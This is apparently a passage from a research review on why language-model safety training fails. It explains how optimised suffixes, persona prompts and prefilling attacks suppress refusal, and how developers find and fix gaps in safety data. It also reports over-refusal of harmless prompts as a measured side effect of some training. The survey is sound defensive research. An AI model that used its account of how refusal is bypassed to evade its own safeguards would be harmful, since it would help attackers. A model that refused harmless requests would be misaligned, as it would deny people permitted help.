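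Their other measurements suggest that the safety signal only partly survives. Average activity in the middle layers was lower under attack than for plain harmful requests, by 44% in Llama 2 and 28% in Llama 3. The researchers also divided each head's activity among the prompt's tokens. The attack text pushed the suppressed heads down by about 1.5 standard deviations and the strengthened heads up by about the same amount, while the words of the harmful request affected both groups similarly. The strengthened heads may therefore be responding to text that looks like a jailbreak as well as to the harm in the request.

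### Attacks that resemble safe inputs

Attacked prompts can look harmless inside the model even if part of the safety signal survives. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found that attacked prompts resembled harmless ones inside small models trained on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with material to perform it on, and its safety depended on the combination, just as designing a bicycle is harmless but designing a bomb is harmful. The models learned to answer unsafe inputs with a fixed token that stood for a refusal.

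The researchers wrote all the data, so they could create a coverage gap on purpose. They left some task tokens out of the safety data, even though each did exactly the same thing as a token they included. This imitates a request in a language that the refusal examples don't cover. They also built attacks that mixed a safe task with an unsafe one, and attacks that added embeddings optimised with gradients.

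For an input with activation a, they compared its distances from the average unsafe and the average safe activation:

τ = ‖a − mean unsafe‖ − ‖a − mean safe‖

A positive τ means that the input is closer to the safe average. Safety fine-tuning had separated safe and unsafe inputs through small weight changes that strongly affected unsafe inputs but barely affected safe ones. Successful attacks of all three types moved towards the safe inputs, and the weight changes barely affected these attacks either. More effective attacks tended to resemble safe inputs more closely.

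Inputs that the safety data lacked by design produced the same internal pattern as optimised ones, so a developer who finds that an attack resembles a safe input can't infer from this alone that examples are missing. The evidence comes from an artificial setting, though. Jain and colleagues confirmed in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B that safe and unsafe inputs form separate groups, but they compared the attacks only in the small models.

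They also measured the length of the gradient of the model's most likely output with respect to the input, which is similar to the gradient norm used for saliency. Safety fine-tuning made this gradient smaller for unsafe inputs and larger for safe ones. The values for the stronger attacks began to overlap with those for safe inputs. A prompt that gets past refusal could therefore have higher raw saliency scores across its tokens than the plain request, simply because the model processes it as safe. Comparing each token's share of the total saliency would avoid this problem.

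*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how an attack can look safe by one measure and harmful by another. Chua and colleagues distinguished a direction for harmfulness, taken from the last token of the user's instruction, from a direction for refusal, taken from the template tokens that follow the instruction. In the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the two are nearly independent. Prompts that assign the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Automatically reworded requests suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal high, and requests disguised as computer code suppressed both. While the model wrote its harmful answers, the harmfulness signal came back, though more weakly for the code prompts. Chua and colleagues did not test optimised suffixes, so it's unclear which of these patterns suffixes would follow.

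### Missing data or a fragile feature

Unlike a past-tense "did", a meaningless string with high saliency gives a developer no topic or phrasing to use in new training examples. The string may still exploit a gap in the safety data, or an internal feature that refusal depends on too heavily.

Some suffixes that look random to people may be meaningful to the model. *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) concluded that optimised suffixes may contain meaningful features, and that harmless fine-tuning data can easily introduce features that undermine refusals. If a suffix worked by imitating a particular style of writing, the safety training data would be missing refusals of harmful requests in that style.

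Internal attribution can also sometimes identify specific words in the training data. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse several known types of jailbreak, then examined the main directions in which training had shifted its activations. The largest shift predicted refusals. Smaller shifts corresponded to particular wording, such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical" for one and mentions of ChatGPT for another. Removing a direction tied to both imaginary scenarios and forced cheerful openings made the model stop refusing one type of jailbreak, but it still refused the others.

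This is the best evidence that a direction inside a model can lead back to a pattern in its safety data. But the data contained that pattern, so the method is better at finding shortcuts than gaps. A developer could check which known types of attack have no direction of their own, but a missing direction would not prove a gap because, as Pan and colleagues point out, features the model learned before safety training may not appear among the shifts.

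*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a fragile internal feature. It used language models to write matching stories for 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, then subtracted the average activations for one concept in each pair from those for its opposite. It then measured how an optimised suffix changed the activation at the last template token. The largest shifts were towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. In Qwen3 8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher.

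To test whether these shifts mattered, the researchers pushed the activations back in the opposite direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of Qwen3's answers fell from 0.527 to 0.079, while pushing in random directions reduced it to 0.377. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average fell from 0.340 to 0.201, compared with 0.332 for random directions. The models still refused at most 0.6% of harmless requests, so the drop did not come from refusing everything.

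The concept names are less reliable evidence than the effect of the steering. Scherbakov and colleagues chose the concepts for their relevance to safety, so those that shifted most were likely to have alarming names. They also warn that a high reading can come from a neighbouring or correlated direction. Gibberish could activate the cipher concept simply by looking like a cipher, so a high reading may not mean that the refusal data needs encoded requests. Measuring the shift with random suffixes would help to rule out this explanation.

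The evidence that optimised suffixes exploit a fragile feature is stronger than the evidence that they exploit missing training data. Random gibberish did not weaken the refusal direction in Arditi and colleagues' test, and Ben-Tov and colleagues' defence worked without new examples. Other repairs aim to make refusal depend less on a few components. Huang and colleagues switched off random attention heads during training so that the model would spread refusal over more of them, and they report greater resistance to jailbreaks. Chua and colleagues added terms to the training loss that strengthen the harmfulness and refusal directions together on harmful prompts. This cut the average success of their test attacks by a factor of about 4.7 in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Developers can also use adversarial training, attacking the refusal feature directly so that the model learns to refuse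 anyway.

The training data may still help make the feature fragile. If nearly all the harmful requests in a safety data set use blunt, alarming language, a few heads that respond to such language may be enough to fit the data, and training then does little to involve others. More varied requests could make the model rely on more heads, even though none of those requests would contain anything like a suffix. Saliency on the suffix could not show which requests to add, because the suffix doesn't reveal how useful examples would differ from the existing data.

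## Weak safety training at later positions of the response

Safety training data lacks responses that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. This may help explain what Qi and colleagues call shallow alignment, in which safety training changes a model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of the response. A model trained this way refuses reliably if its response begins with a refusal, but may comply if it begins some other way.

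### Divergence by position

To measure this, Qi and colleagues compared aligned models, which have had safety training, with their base models, the versions from before post-training. They gave both models the same harmful request and the same first k − 1 tokens of a harmful answer, then measured how far their predictions for token k differed:

D_k = Σ p_aligned(v) · log [ p_aligned(v) / p_base(v) ]

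The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two predictions are identical. Suppose only two tokens are possible, "I" (as in "I cannot") and "Sure". If the aligned model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.2, the divergence is about 1.15. If, at a later position, one model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 and the other gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.005.

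The test used 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark, paired with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

A falling curve is weak evidence about safety by itself, because any two language models may agree more once the preceding text narrows what can follow. The behavioural tests are more convincing. When the researchers started the Llama 2 base model's answers with a stock refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training only had to make it start one. The researchers also tested a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first tokens of the answer and the model continues it. As they prefilled more tokens of a harmful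 answer, the aligned models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training lowers the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is 0.0009. The model then looks safe in ordinary tests, although its behaviour after the first token has not changed.

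### Training on recovery examples

Qi and colleagues tried to fix this with examples in which the response begins with part of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. The training loss for such an example is

−log p(refusal | request, first k tokens of the harmful answer)

They set k to 0 half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise drew k at random from 1 to 100. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests treated this way, along with harmless requests paired with the model's own answers from before the fine-tuning.

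| Attack | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions. The model's general helpfulness score dropped only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The success of suffix attacks fell less than that of prefilling attacks, which the new examples closely resemble. A suffix changes the prompt and acts largely through the template tokens before the answer, so training the model to abandon a harmful answer addresses only part of the suffix's effect.

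### Gradients on weights and gradients on inputs

The explanations for shallow alignment rely on the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, which training uses to update the weights while the text stays fixed. Attackers' suffix optimisers instead hold the weights fixed and use the gradient with respect to the input, as do saliency scores.

A model with one weight θ and one input number e shows how far the two can differ. Let the probability of refusing be p = 1/(1 + exp(−θe)). Then

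∂ log p / ∂θ = (1 − p) · e

∂ log p / ∂e = (1 − p) · θ

If e is zero in every training example, the gradient on the weight θ is also zero, so safety training leaves θ at its pretrained value. If that value is 2, the gradient on the input is still 0.5 × 2 = 1, and an attacker can lower the chance of refusal by making e negative. The attack exploits an input that the training data never varied. But the gradient on the input would be just as large if thousands of safety examples had moved θ to 2, so its size doesn't show how much training θ received.

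Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples to undo its safety training and found that the gradient on the weights was largest at the first few response tokens. Six training steps raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. In a related experiment, full fine-tuning on such examples raised the rate to 88.9%, but to only 4.6% when a constraint kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to those of the original model.

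### Why later positions change little

Bach and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to how left-to-right training distributes its signal. They argue that early tokens have shorter chains of dependency and so receive stronger gradients. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the weights that process them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only its own term. This account is plausible but incomplete, because training on a written refusal also gives every later token its own term in the loss. Their evidence is mostly about the finished models' predictions, not gradients recorded during safety training.

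Lyu and colleagues instead blame the predictability of a refusal's later tokens, which leaves them little gradient at the start of training. The harder part is to show that this remains true as the weights change. If each later token starts with a probability above 1 − ε, their proof tracks the margin ε from one training step to the next:

ε_(k+1) = ε_k + C√(2ε_k) · s + (B/2) · s²

Here s is the step length, and C and B limit how sharply the model's outputs respond to changes in the weights. Later predictions barely move in one step, so they stay nearly certain and produce little gradient in the next step too.

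The guarantee weakens with each step. With C = B = 1, a starting ε of 0.01 and steps of length 0.01, the proof guarantees that later tokens keep a probability above 97% after 10 steps, but only above 35% after 100. Lyu and colleagues therefore assume that the total change in the weights is small. They also assume that training succeeds at the early positions, and prove only that the later ones stay close to the base model.

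A bigger problem is the gap between this assumption and the measured probabilities of around 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the limit on the gradient, C√(2ε), equals C, which is no lower than the limit for a completely uncertain prediction. Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings would do equally well, and they say the measurements support a softer version of the assumption, which the theorem doesn't cover.

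Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a different proof, for training in which the model writes its own responses and learns from a score for harm. Let h_t be the expected harm of the full response given its first t tokens. The part of the harm gradient that comes from position t is the average, over the preceding text, of

Cov( h_t , ∇ log p(y_t | earlier tokens) )

where y_t is the token at position t and the gradient is on the weights. Suppose a response is harmful if it begins with "Sure" and harmless if it begins with "I". Once the first token is in place, h_t is the same whatever the tenth token is, so the covariance is zero and training has no reason to change the prediction there. Young concludes that shallow alignment is the best solution to the usual objective, and not the result of poor optimisation.

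A real response that begins with "Sure" may still leave out the dangerous details, so its opening does not fully determine whether it is harmful. Young's proof covers this case by showing that the gradient at a position shrinks as that position reveals less about the eventual harm. The proof does not apply directly to fine-tuning on written refusals, where the loss rewards matching each token.

Two other results suggest that the order in which a model writes tokens matters less than the point where the outcome is settled. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) studied LLaDA, a diffusion language model that can fill in masked tokens in any order. The aligned and base versions differed most on the first tokens filled in, whether the order was left to right, random or based on confidence, so left-to-right training can't explain the pattern. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that learns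 to assess a request and commit to a decision before replying. It diverged from the untrained version throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and then progressively less.

### A detector for undertrained tokens

Bach and colleagues wanted to locate weak training more precisely than the KL divergence can, since that gives only one number per position. They call a token base-favored if the base model gives it a higher probability than the aligned model does. Their detector works as follows:

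1. Take a harmful request and the beginning of a response that avoids an immediate refusal.
2. Run the base model and the aligned model on this text and record each model's logit for every possible next token.
3. Subtract the aligned model's logit from the base model's.
4. Flag the k tokens with the largest differences. The training experiments use k = 100.

Bach and colleagues counted base-favored tokens in responses to harmful requests with such openings and in responses to harmless instructions. There were about 45 for harmful requests and 30 for harmless ones at the first positions, and about 35 and 25 from position 15 onwards. They interpret the higher counts for harmful requests as a sign of incomplete safety training.

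They then penalised the flagged tokens while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was generating text. The penalty, which they subtracted from the token's logit, was

α · (logit_base − logit_aligned)

If a token has a logit of 5 in the base model and 3 in the aligned model, α = 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, which lowers the aligned model's logit to 2. The success rate of a four-token prefilling attack fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on most general tests changed by no more than two points, but the score on a test of recognising toxic text fell from 53.3 to 48.6.

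This method requires running two models at once, so Bach and colleagues also built the correction into training. Their loss penalises the squares of the flagged tokens' logits on 330 harmful examples. It also trains the model to match a teacher whose logits are 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's. These are the results for stronger prefilling attacks that used longer openings:

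| Model | Success before (%) | Success after (%) | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 23.0 | 0.5 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90.1 | 14.8 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 85.9 | 44.3 | 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.1 | 16.4 | 83 |

### What the flagged tokens measure

The improvement is real, but it doesn't show that the detector found undertrained tokens. Suppose the base model gives the next tokens "Sure", "I" and "Step" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and safety training changes these to 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. The base-favored tokens are "Sure" and "Step", the ones training made less likely. If training had had no effect at this position, no token would be base-favored. A high count of base-favored tokens can therefore mean that training had a strong effect.

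The counts fit this reading because they are highest at the early positions, where training changed the model most. Bach and colleagues attribute the early counts to competition between the two models' preferences and the later ones to insufficient training, so both high and low counts would support their account. They report that the flagged tokens became more frequent after the targeted training, which they take as confirmation that the penalty worked, but the tokens should have become rarer if they marked unfinished training. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) uses the same kind of gap between an aligned and a base model to identify tokens that the aligned model relies on for safe responses.

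The flagged tokens don't suggest what data to add, either. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, the conference version of the paper by Bach and colleagues, lists the most frequent ones, starting with a special token that marks the end of a text (117 occurrences), an opening bracket (72) and a line break (71). Most of the rest are punctuation, spacing and common words. Post-training also teaches a model how to format its answers and when to stop, so these tokens may have little to do with safety. In addition, the counts of 45 and 30 came from comparing a Llama 3.1 8B base model with an aligned Llama 3 8B Instruct model, so some of the differences may come from the change of version.

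The penalty may work simply because it pushes the aligned model further from the base model, in the direction that post-training had already moved it. It does this by subtracting α times the difference between the base and aligned logits, which could strengthen refusals whether or not the flagged tokens were undertrained. The training method's results are ambiguous for the same reason, since its teacher also exaggerates the difference between the two models. The method's penalty on squared logits also pulls each flagged logit towards zero, so it can raise the logit of a token that training had already pushed below zero. Penalising an equal number of other tokens by the same amount would help show whether the detector's choice of tokens matters.

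Targeted training seems to work little better than training on recovery examples, at least for Llama 2 7B Chat. Bach and colleagues found that the method of Qi and colleagues, which trains on recovery examples and uses no detector, reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks from 23.0% to 0.8%. Targeted training reduced it to 0.5%, a difference of about one of the 384 test prompts. Suffix attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time after training on recovery examples and 0.4% after targeted training, with standard deviations of 3.6 and 0.9 percentage points over five runs.

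### A gap in the data or an effect of the objective

Lyu and colleagues provide the clearest test of whether the training data causes this weakness. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues released, using three versions of the responses. The first version contained plain refusals. The second put the same refusals after the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer. In the third, the response began as a refusal, 50 tokens of a harmful answer were inserted, and the model was trained to refuse again after them. For the third version, they tried 32 random insertion points per example and kept the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text.

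| Training examples | Success of harmful opening, 25 tokens (%) | Same, 100 tokens (%) | Success of harmful text inserted into a refusal, 25 tokens (%) | Same, 100 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
| Refusals after inserted harmful text | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

The first two versions used the same requests, refusals and form of loss, so the harmful openings must explain most of the difference between them. That is strong evidence of a coverage gap. The protection was also strongest in situations like the training examples. A model that had learned to recover from harmful openings was less reliable when the harmful text came after it had begun to refuse.

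However, changing the training procedure can help without new data. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained models to prefer safe responses over unsafe ones, introducing the examples in stages from easy to hard. Standard training of this kind limits how far the model moves from a fixed reference copy, but they updated the copy between stages. With the same examples, the average success rate of prefilling attacks across three models fell from about 45% to 23%.

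To see how far into the response the training reached, the researchers measured how much it lowered the log-probability of each token in unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction rose from 3.3 with standard training to 9.0 with the new method. But the total reduction over the first 128 or so positions also roughly tripled, so the new method seems to have strengthened training at all positions rather than shifted it towards later tokens. Updating the reference copy lets the model move further from its starting point, which may explain much of the increase.

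The objective also helps explain why the data has this gap. When a model learns from its own responses and already begins with a refusal, it rarely produces harmful openings that it could learn to recover from. Collecting more responses this way would not close the gap. Young's proposed fix adds a penalty for failing to turn back after a harmful opening, and takes those openings from a separate source. If β is the strength of the penalty at a given position, the optimal model has β added to its log-odds of turning back there. With β = 5, a 1% chance becomes about 60%. The fix requires both a new objective and text that ordinary safety data lacks.

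Weak training at later positions is thus a data gap that the usual objectives tend to leave in place. Saliency scores on the words of a prompt are poorly suited to finding it, because a missing training example can have exactly the same prompt as an existing one. Developers can find it without gradients by starting the model's response with harmful text of different lengths and checking whether the model then switches to a refusal.

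## Measuring coverage from the data instead of from attacks

Developers can look for gaps in safety data without attacking the model. They can count what the data contains, have another model grade it, or check which internal features it activates. The attack-based diagnostic has to outperform these methods to be worth using, since they don't require interpreting a meaningless suffix.

### Features that the data never activates

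Internal features come from a sparse autoencoder, which describes a model's activation at one layer using only a few of them at a time. In the version that Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, describe, each feature f has a direction w_f, and its strength for an activation x is

z_f = max(0, x · w_f)

The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Σ z_f w_f. Training looks for directions that minimise

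‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_f

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second pushes most strengths to zero. The autoencoders in *Qwen-Scope*, which the Qwen team released for its own language models, instead keep only the 50 or 100 strongest features.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the feature directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The strengths are then 3, 4 and 5. Keeping only the strongest feature gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which rebuilds the activation exactly. In Qwen3 8B, an activation has 4,096 numbers and the autoencoder has about 65,000 features. To describe a feature, researchers can collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what those texts have in common.

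The Qwen team used these features to extend a safety data set:

1. Run the existing safety examples (the seed data) through the model and find the safety-relevant features that none of them activates. With a larger budget, add those that they rarely activate.
2. Have a language model turn each feature's description into a plain request, then rewrite the request in several jailbreak styles.
3. Pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers.
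4. Keep an example only if it activates the intended feature.

The new examples activated 99.74% of the safety-relevant features. The same number of safety examples written without target features missed a substantial share of them. Step 4 makes high coverage almost inevitable, so the training results are the more important test. The team fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 50,000 general examples and various amounts of safety data. The existing safety examples came from WildJailbreak, a public dataset.

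| Safety examples added | Attack success (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 3.5 | 61.75 |
| 8,000 existing | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 synthetic without target features | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 synthetic for target features | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |

Accuracy gives equal weight to resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts. The feature-guided set of 8,000 safety examples came within a point of the accuracy reached with 120,000 existing examples. But it was more accurate than the other sets of 8,000 only because the model trained on it refused fewer harmless prompts. Attacks on that model succeeded slightly more often than with either control. The test prompts came from the same collection as the seed data, so they may include few of the rare situations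 that the new examples address.

The drop in over-refusal may also be partly due to chance. Over-refusal was 34.5% with 8,000 existing safety examples, 43.0% with 40,000 and 21.5% with 120,000, so it did not change steadily with the amount of data. But the team got very similar results when a different language model wrote the feature-guided examples, which makes pure chance less likely.

Li and colleagues use a similar procedure but decide what is missing by comparison with an anchor corpus, a large body of text that represents the target task. Their coverage score is

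FAC = (task-relevant features active in the training data) / (task-relevant features active in the anchor corpus)

For each missing feature, they generate a few candidate texts and pick one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly. They show both to a language model as a guide for writing more examples. Coverage correlated with task performance (r = 0.95). On a test of instruction following, training on 2,000 of these examples worked about as well as training on 300,000 from an earlier method. Their other tasks were toxicity detection, reward modelling and behaviour steering, so the results don't show whether the method would make refusals more robust.

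A feature-by-feature score can miss combinations, such as harmful requests in the past tense, and their theory also shows why this matters. The theory bounds a model's error partly by the KL divergence between the feature distributions of the target task and the training data. If a combination occurs in the target task but never in the training data, this divergence is infinite, even when the coverage score is a perfect 1.

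Language can cause a similar problem. The Qwen team identified features that respond to toxic text in English, then used them to detect toxic text in other languages. The features worked well in Russian and French but less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. A data set could therefore activate the features for a harm in English but miss some of the features the model uses for the same harm in Amharic.

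### Counts of form and content

Simple counts can suggest where to look for gaps, as the study of grammatical mood by Klerings and colleagues shows. In three post-training collections, they found that most prompts were commands and 96% to 97% were in the active voice. They also tested 16 models with up to 70 billion parameters on harmful requests in eight grammatical forms. The most effective form raised the attack success rate over ten tries by 15 to 71 percentage points compared with commands, depending on the model.

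The worst form was the conditional for every model, yet the counts had only distinguished commands from questions and active from passive. They supported a general suspicion about narrow phrasing but would not have identified the largest weakness. Retraining Llama 3.1 8B showed which forms needed their own examples:

| Form of the harmful request | No safety examples (%) | Safety prompts all commands (%) | Safety prompts in varied forms (%) |
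|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Conditional | 90 | 85 | 8 |
| Nominalised (verbs turned into nouns) | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Question about the future | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Passive question | 76 | 49 | 13 |

The figures are attack success rates over ten tries. The safety prompts in the middle column included neither statements nor conditionals. Training on commands protected the model against statements but hardly at all against conditionals. Klerings and colleagues suggest that commands and statements may both express the harmful intent more explicitly than conditionals do. A developer therefore can't tell from a count of zero whether new examples would help.

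To repair the gap, the researchers had a language model paraphrase the safety prompts in varied forms, without any attack to guide it. Scores on general tests stayed about the same. The researchers present this as evidence about the cause rather than a general fix, since any data set will have some bias left. They also found that the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues did not remove the sensitivity to grammar, so repairing a gap in response positions can leave a gap in prompts.

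Audits can also count subjects and languages. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined 21 safety resources in Hausa, Swahili and French. They checked each language separately because a collection that covers many languages may contain very little usable material in one of them. For each language, they recorded whether people had written the text in that language or translated it, who had labelled it, and which of six kinds of harm it covered.

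French and Swahili each had original material for four of the six harms, and Hausa for two. None of the resources covered self-harm in Hausa, even in translation. For sexual content, Hausa and Swahili had only translations or adaptations of foreign text, which may miss the indirect ways speakers refer to the subject.

The audit also found material that was weaker than its description suggested. One project used the same process to translate policy documents into Swahili and Hausa. On the project's own quality scale, the Swahili version scored 93.30 and the Hausa version scored 66.37, below the minimum of 70, but the project released both. Another resource was described as having 986 Hausa prompts, but only 300 were released. A Swahili set with 101,014 items combined three earlier collections, so adding up the sizes of all the sets would count the same posts several times.

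Most of these resources are collections of labelled hate speech or test prompts, not examples for teaching a model to refuse. The audit therefore shows what data developers would struggle to find in public. A company's private refusal data might still cover self-harm in Hausa, for example. One person assessed each language in each resource, with joint review of difficult cases. The researchers also mapped at least ten systems of harm categories onto their own six, so some of the category boundaries depend on their judgement.

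### Goals and responses that lack support

A language model can grade training examples against goals that are hard to count. Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data*, first have a model question the developer and split a broad aim into specific subgoals. A grader then gives each training example a score A between 0 and 1 for each subgoal s, with a short explanation. The coverage of the subgoal is the average over all N examples:

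Ā(s) = (1/N) Σ A(example i, s)

If the average falls below a threshold, another model summarises the explanations for the low-scoring examples and suggests what to add.

To test the grader, the researchers deleted examples containing certain keywords and checked which scores fell. Deleting the health-related bills from a set of legal summaries lowered the score for health terminology from 0.232 to 0.022. Across six such deletions, the score for the affected subgoal fell by 9% to 91%, while ten of the twelve other scores changed by less than 3%. Real gaps may be harder to detect, because deleting a whole topic creates an unusually clean gap.

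One of the exceptions shows a problem with using an average. Deleting bills that mentioned money raised the score for health terminology by 21%, because health bills made up a larger share of what was left. Similarly, 100 good refusals of past-tense requests would give a score of about 0.01 in a set of 10,000 examples and 0.005 in a set of 20,000, even if 100 refusals were enough in both cases.

The method also improved training on summaries of financial reports. A model trained on 4,375 examples chosen by their scores was rated 4.12 out of 5, compared with 3.77 for one trained on 9,216 unselected examples. Adding synthetic examples for the weak subgoals raised the rating to 4.20. The comparison did not include a model trained on 4,375 randomly chosen examples, and the method was not tested on refusals. To apply it to safety data, a developer would need subgoals such as "refuses harmful requests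 phrased as conditionals", so they would already have to suspect the gap.

Some gaps arise while the data is being made, and developers can find them by recording failures. In *Safety for Whom?*, the researchers prompted Qwen3 8B to refuse harmful requests about political persuasion and used a guard model to check the replies. After one attempt each, 8,009 requests (19.88%) had no acceptable refusal. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced this to 79 (0.20%). The paper doesn't claim that including the recovered requests made the final model safer.

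Training on the more complete refusal data raised refusals of harmful political requests from 9.47% to 84.75%, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 2% to 74%. The data had a larger gap in harmless examples close to the boundary between requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer. The researchers wrote pairs of similar requests, one on each side of that boundary. In a separate run, adding about 5,000 of the harmless ones cut refusals of new harmless requests of this kind from 32.94% to 4.16%. Refusals of their harmful counterparts fell from 91.88% to 87.72%.

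### Comparing the data with the model's own answers

A rare kind of example may be unnecessary because the model already behaves well without it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, therefore choose safety examples by comparing them with what the model does now. (Base-favored tokens use the model's behaviour too, but compare it with the base model.) The researchers use 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers to calculate an average activation for each kind of response. For any request and response d, the refusal score at one layer is

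s(d) = cos(h, mean refusal) − cos(h, mean harmful answer)

where h is the activation at the end of the response and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Averaging over all layers gives R(d). The value of a training example is

R(request, refusal from the data set) − R(request, model's own answer)

Suppose the refusal from the data set scores 0.30. If the model already refuses and its answer scores 0.28, the example is worth 0.02. If the model complies and its answer scores −0.20, the example is worth 0.50.

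The researchers tested this on a common problem, that fine-tuning a model for tasks such as maths or translation can weaken its refusals. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples, drawing on two public safety sets. These are the average attack success rates for Llama 3 8B over seven tasks:

| Safety examples | From BeaverTails (%) | From Aegis (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24 | 20.24 |
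| Random | 59.23 | 7.50 |
| Balanced across kinds of harm | 27.89 | 6.04 |
| Largest gap to the model's own answer | 13.70 | 4.31 |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made the model less safe than adding no safety examples, probably because the set is noisy. Zhang and colleagues chose only from harmful requests paired with refusals, so part of their advantage over random selection comes from excluding bad examples. The balanced selection also used only such pairs, so it is a fairer comparison than random selection.

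In another test with 100 selected examples, they ranked the pairs either by the refusal score alone or by the gap to the model's own answer. Using the gap lowered attack success from 6.74% to 3.22% with BeaverTails and from 3.36% to 0.67% with Aegis. This supports the general idea of choosing data by the model's failures. However, the method found those failures using harmful requests from an existing collection, with no optimised attack. Models with stronger protection also generally refused more harmless requests.

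### Tracing unsafe answers to training examples

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to an output. A common method compares gradients with respect to the model's weights. Let g_z be the gradient of the loss on training example z, and g_t the gradient of the loss on a target answer. A training step of size η on z changes the weights by −η g_z, which changes the loss on the target answer by about

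−η (g_t · g_z)

If g_t · g_z is positive, training on z lowers this loss and makes the target answer more likely. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, use the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so that examples don't score highly just because their gradients are long:

influence of z = η · (g_t · g_z) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_z‖)

Suppose the target is a harmful answer with gradient (3, 4). A training example with gradient (6, 8) has a cosine of (18 + 32)/(5 × 10) = 1 with the target, so it strongly supports the harmful answer. An example with gradient (4, −3) has a cosine of 0 and has no effect on it. A refusal with gradient (−3, −4) has a cosine of −1 and counteracts it.

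Their method, DABUF, ranks all training examples by this score and removes the highest-ranked ones. The researchers tested it by mixing 97 unsafe conversations from ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations, into about 41,700 safe examples. Using the model's own long harmful answers as targets worked poorly, because most of the words are harmless and obscure the signal. DABUF therefore needed a small sample of the unsafe training data, which the researchers found by having a guard model screen the data and checking fewer than 200 candidates by hand. They used the confirmed unsafe examples as the target instead.

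With Llama 3 8B, 51 of the 100 highest-ranked examples were unsafe, compared with 46 for the guard model WildGuard. With unsafe examples from another source, XSTest-Response, the numbers were 57 and 59. The researchers then removed the 100 highest-ranked examples and retrained the model. Attack success fell from 93.3% to 86.7% in the ToxicChat experiment and from 50% to 5% in the XSTest-Response experiment. The tests were small, so these drops amount to two of 30 prompts and nine of 20.

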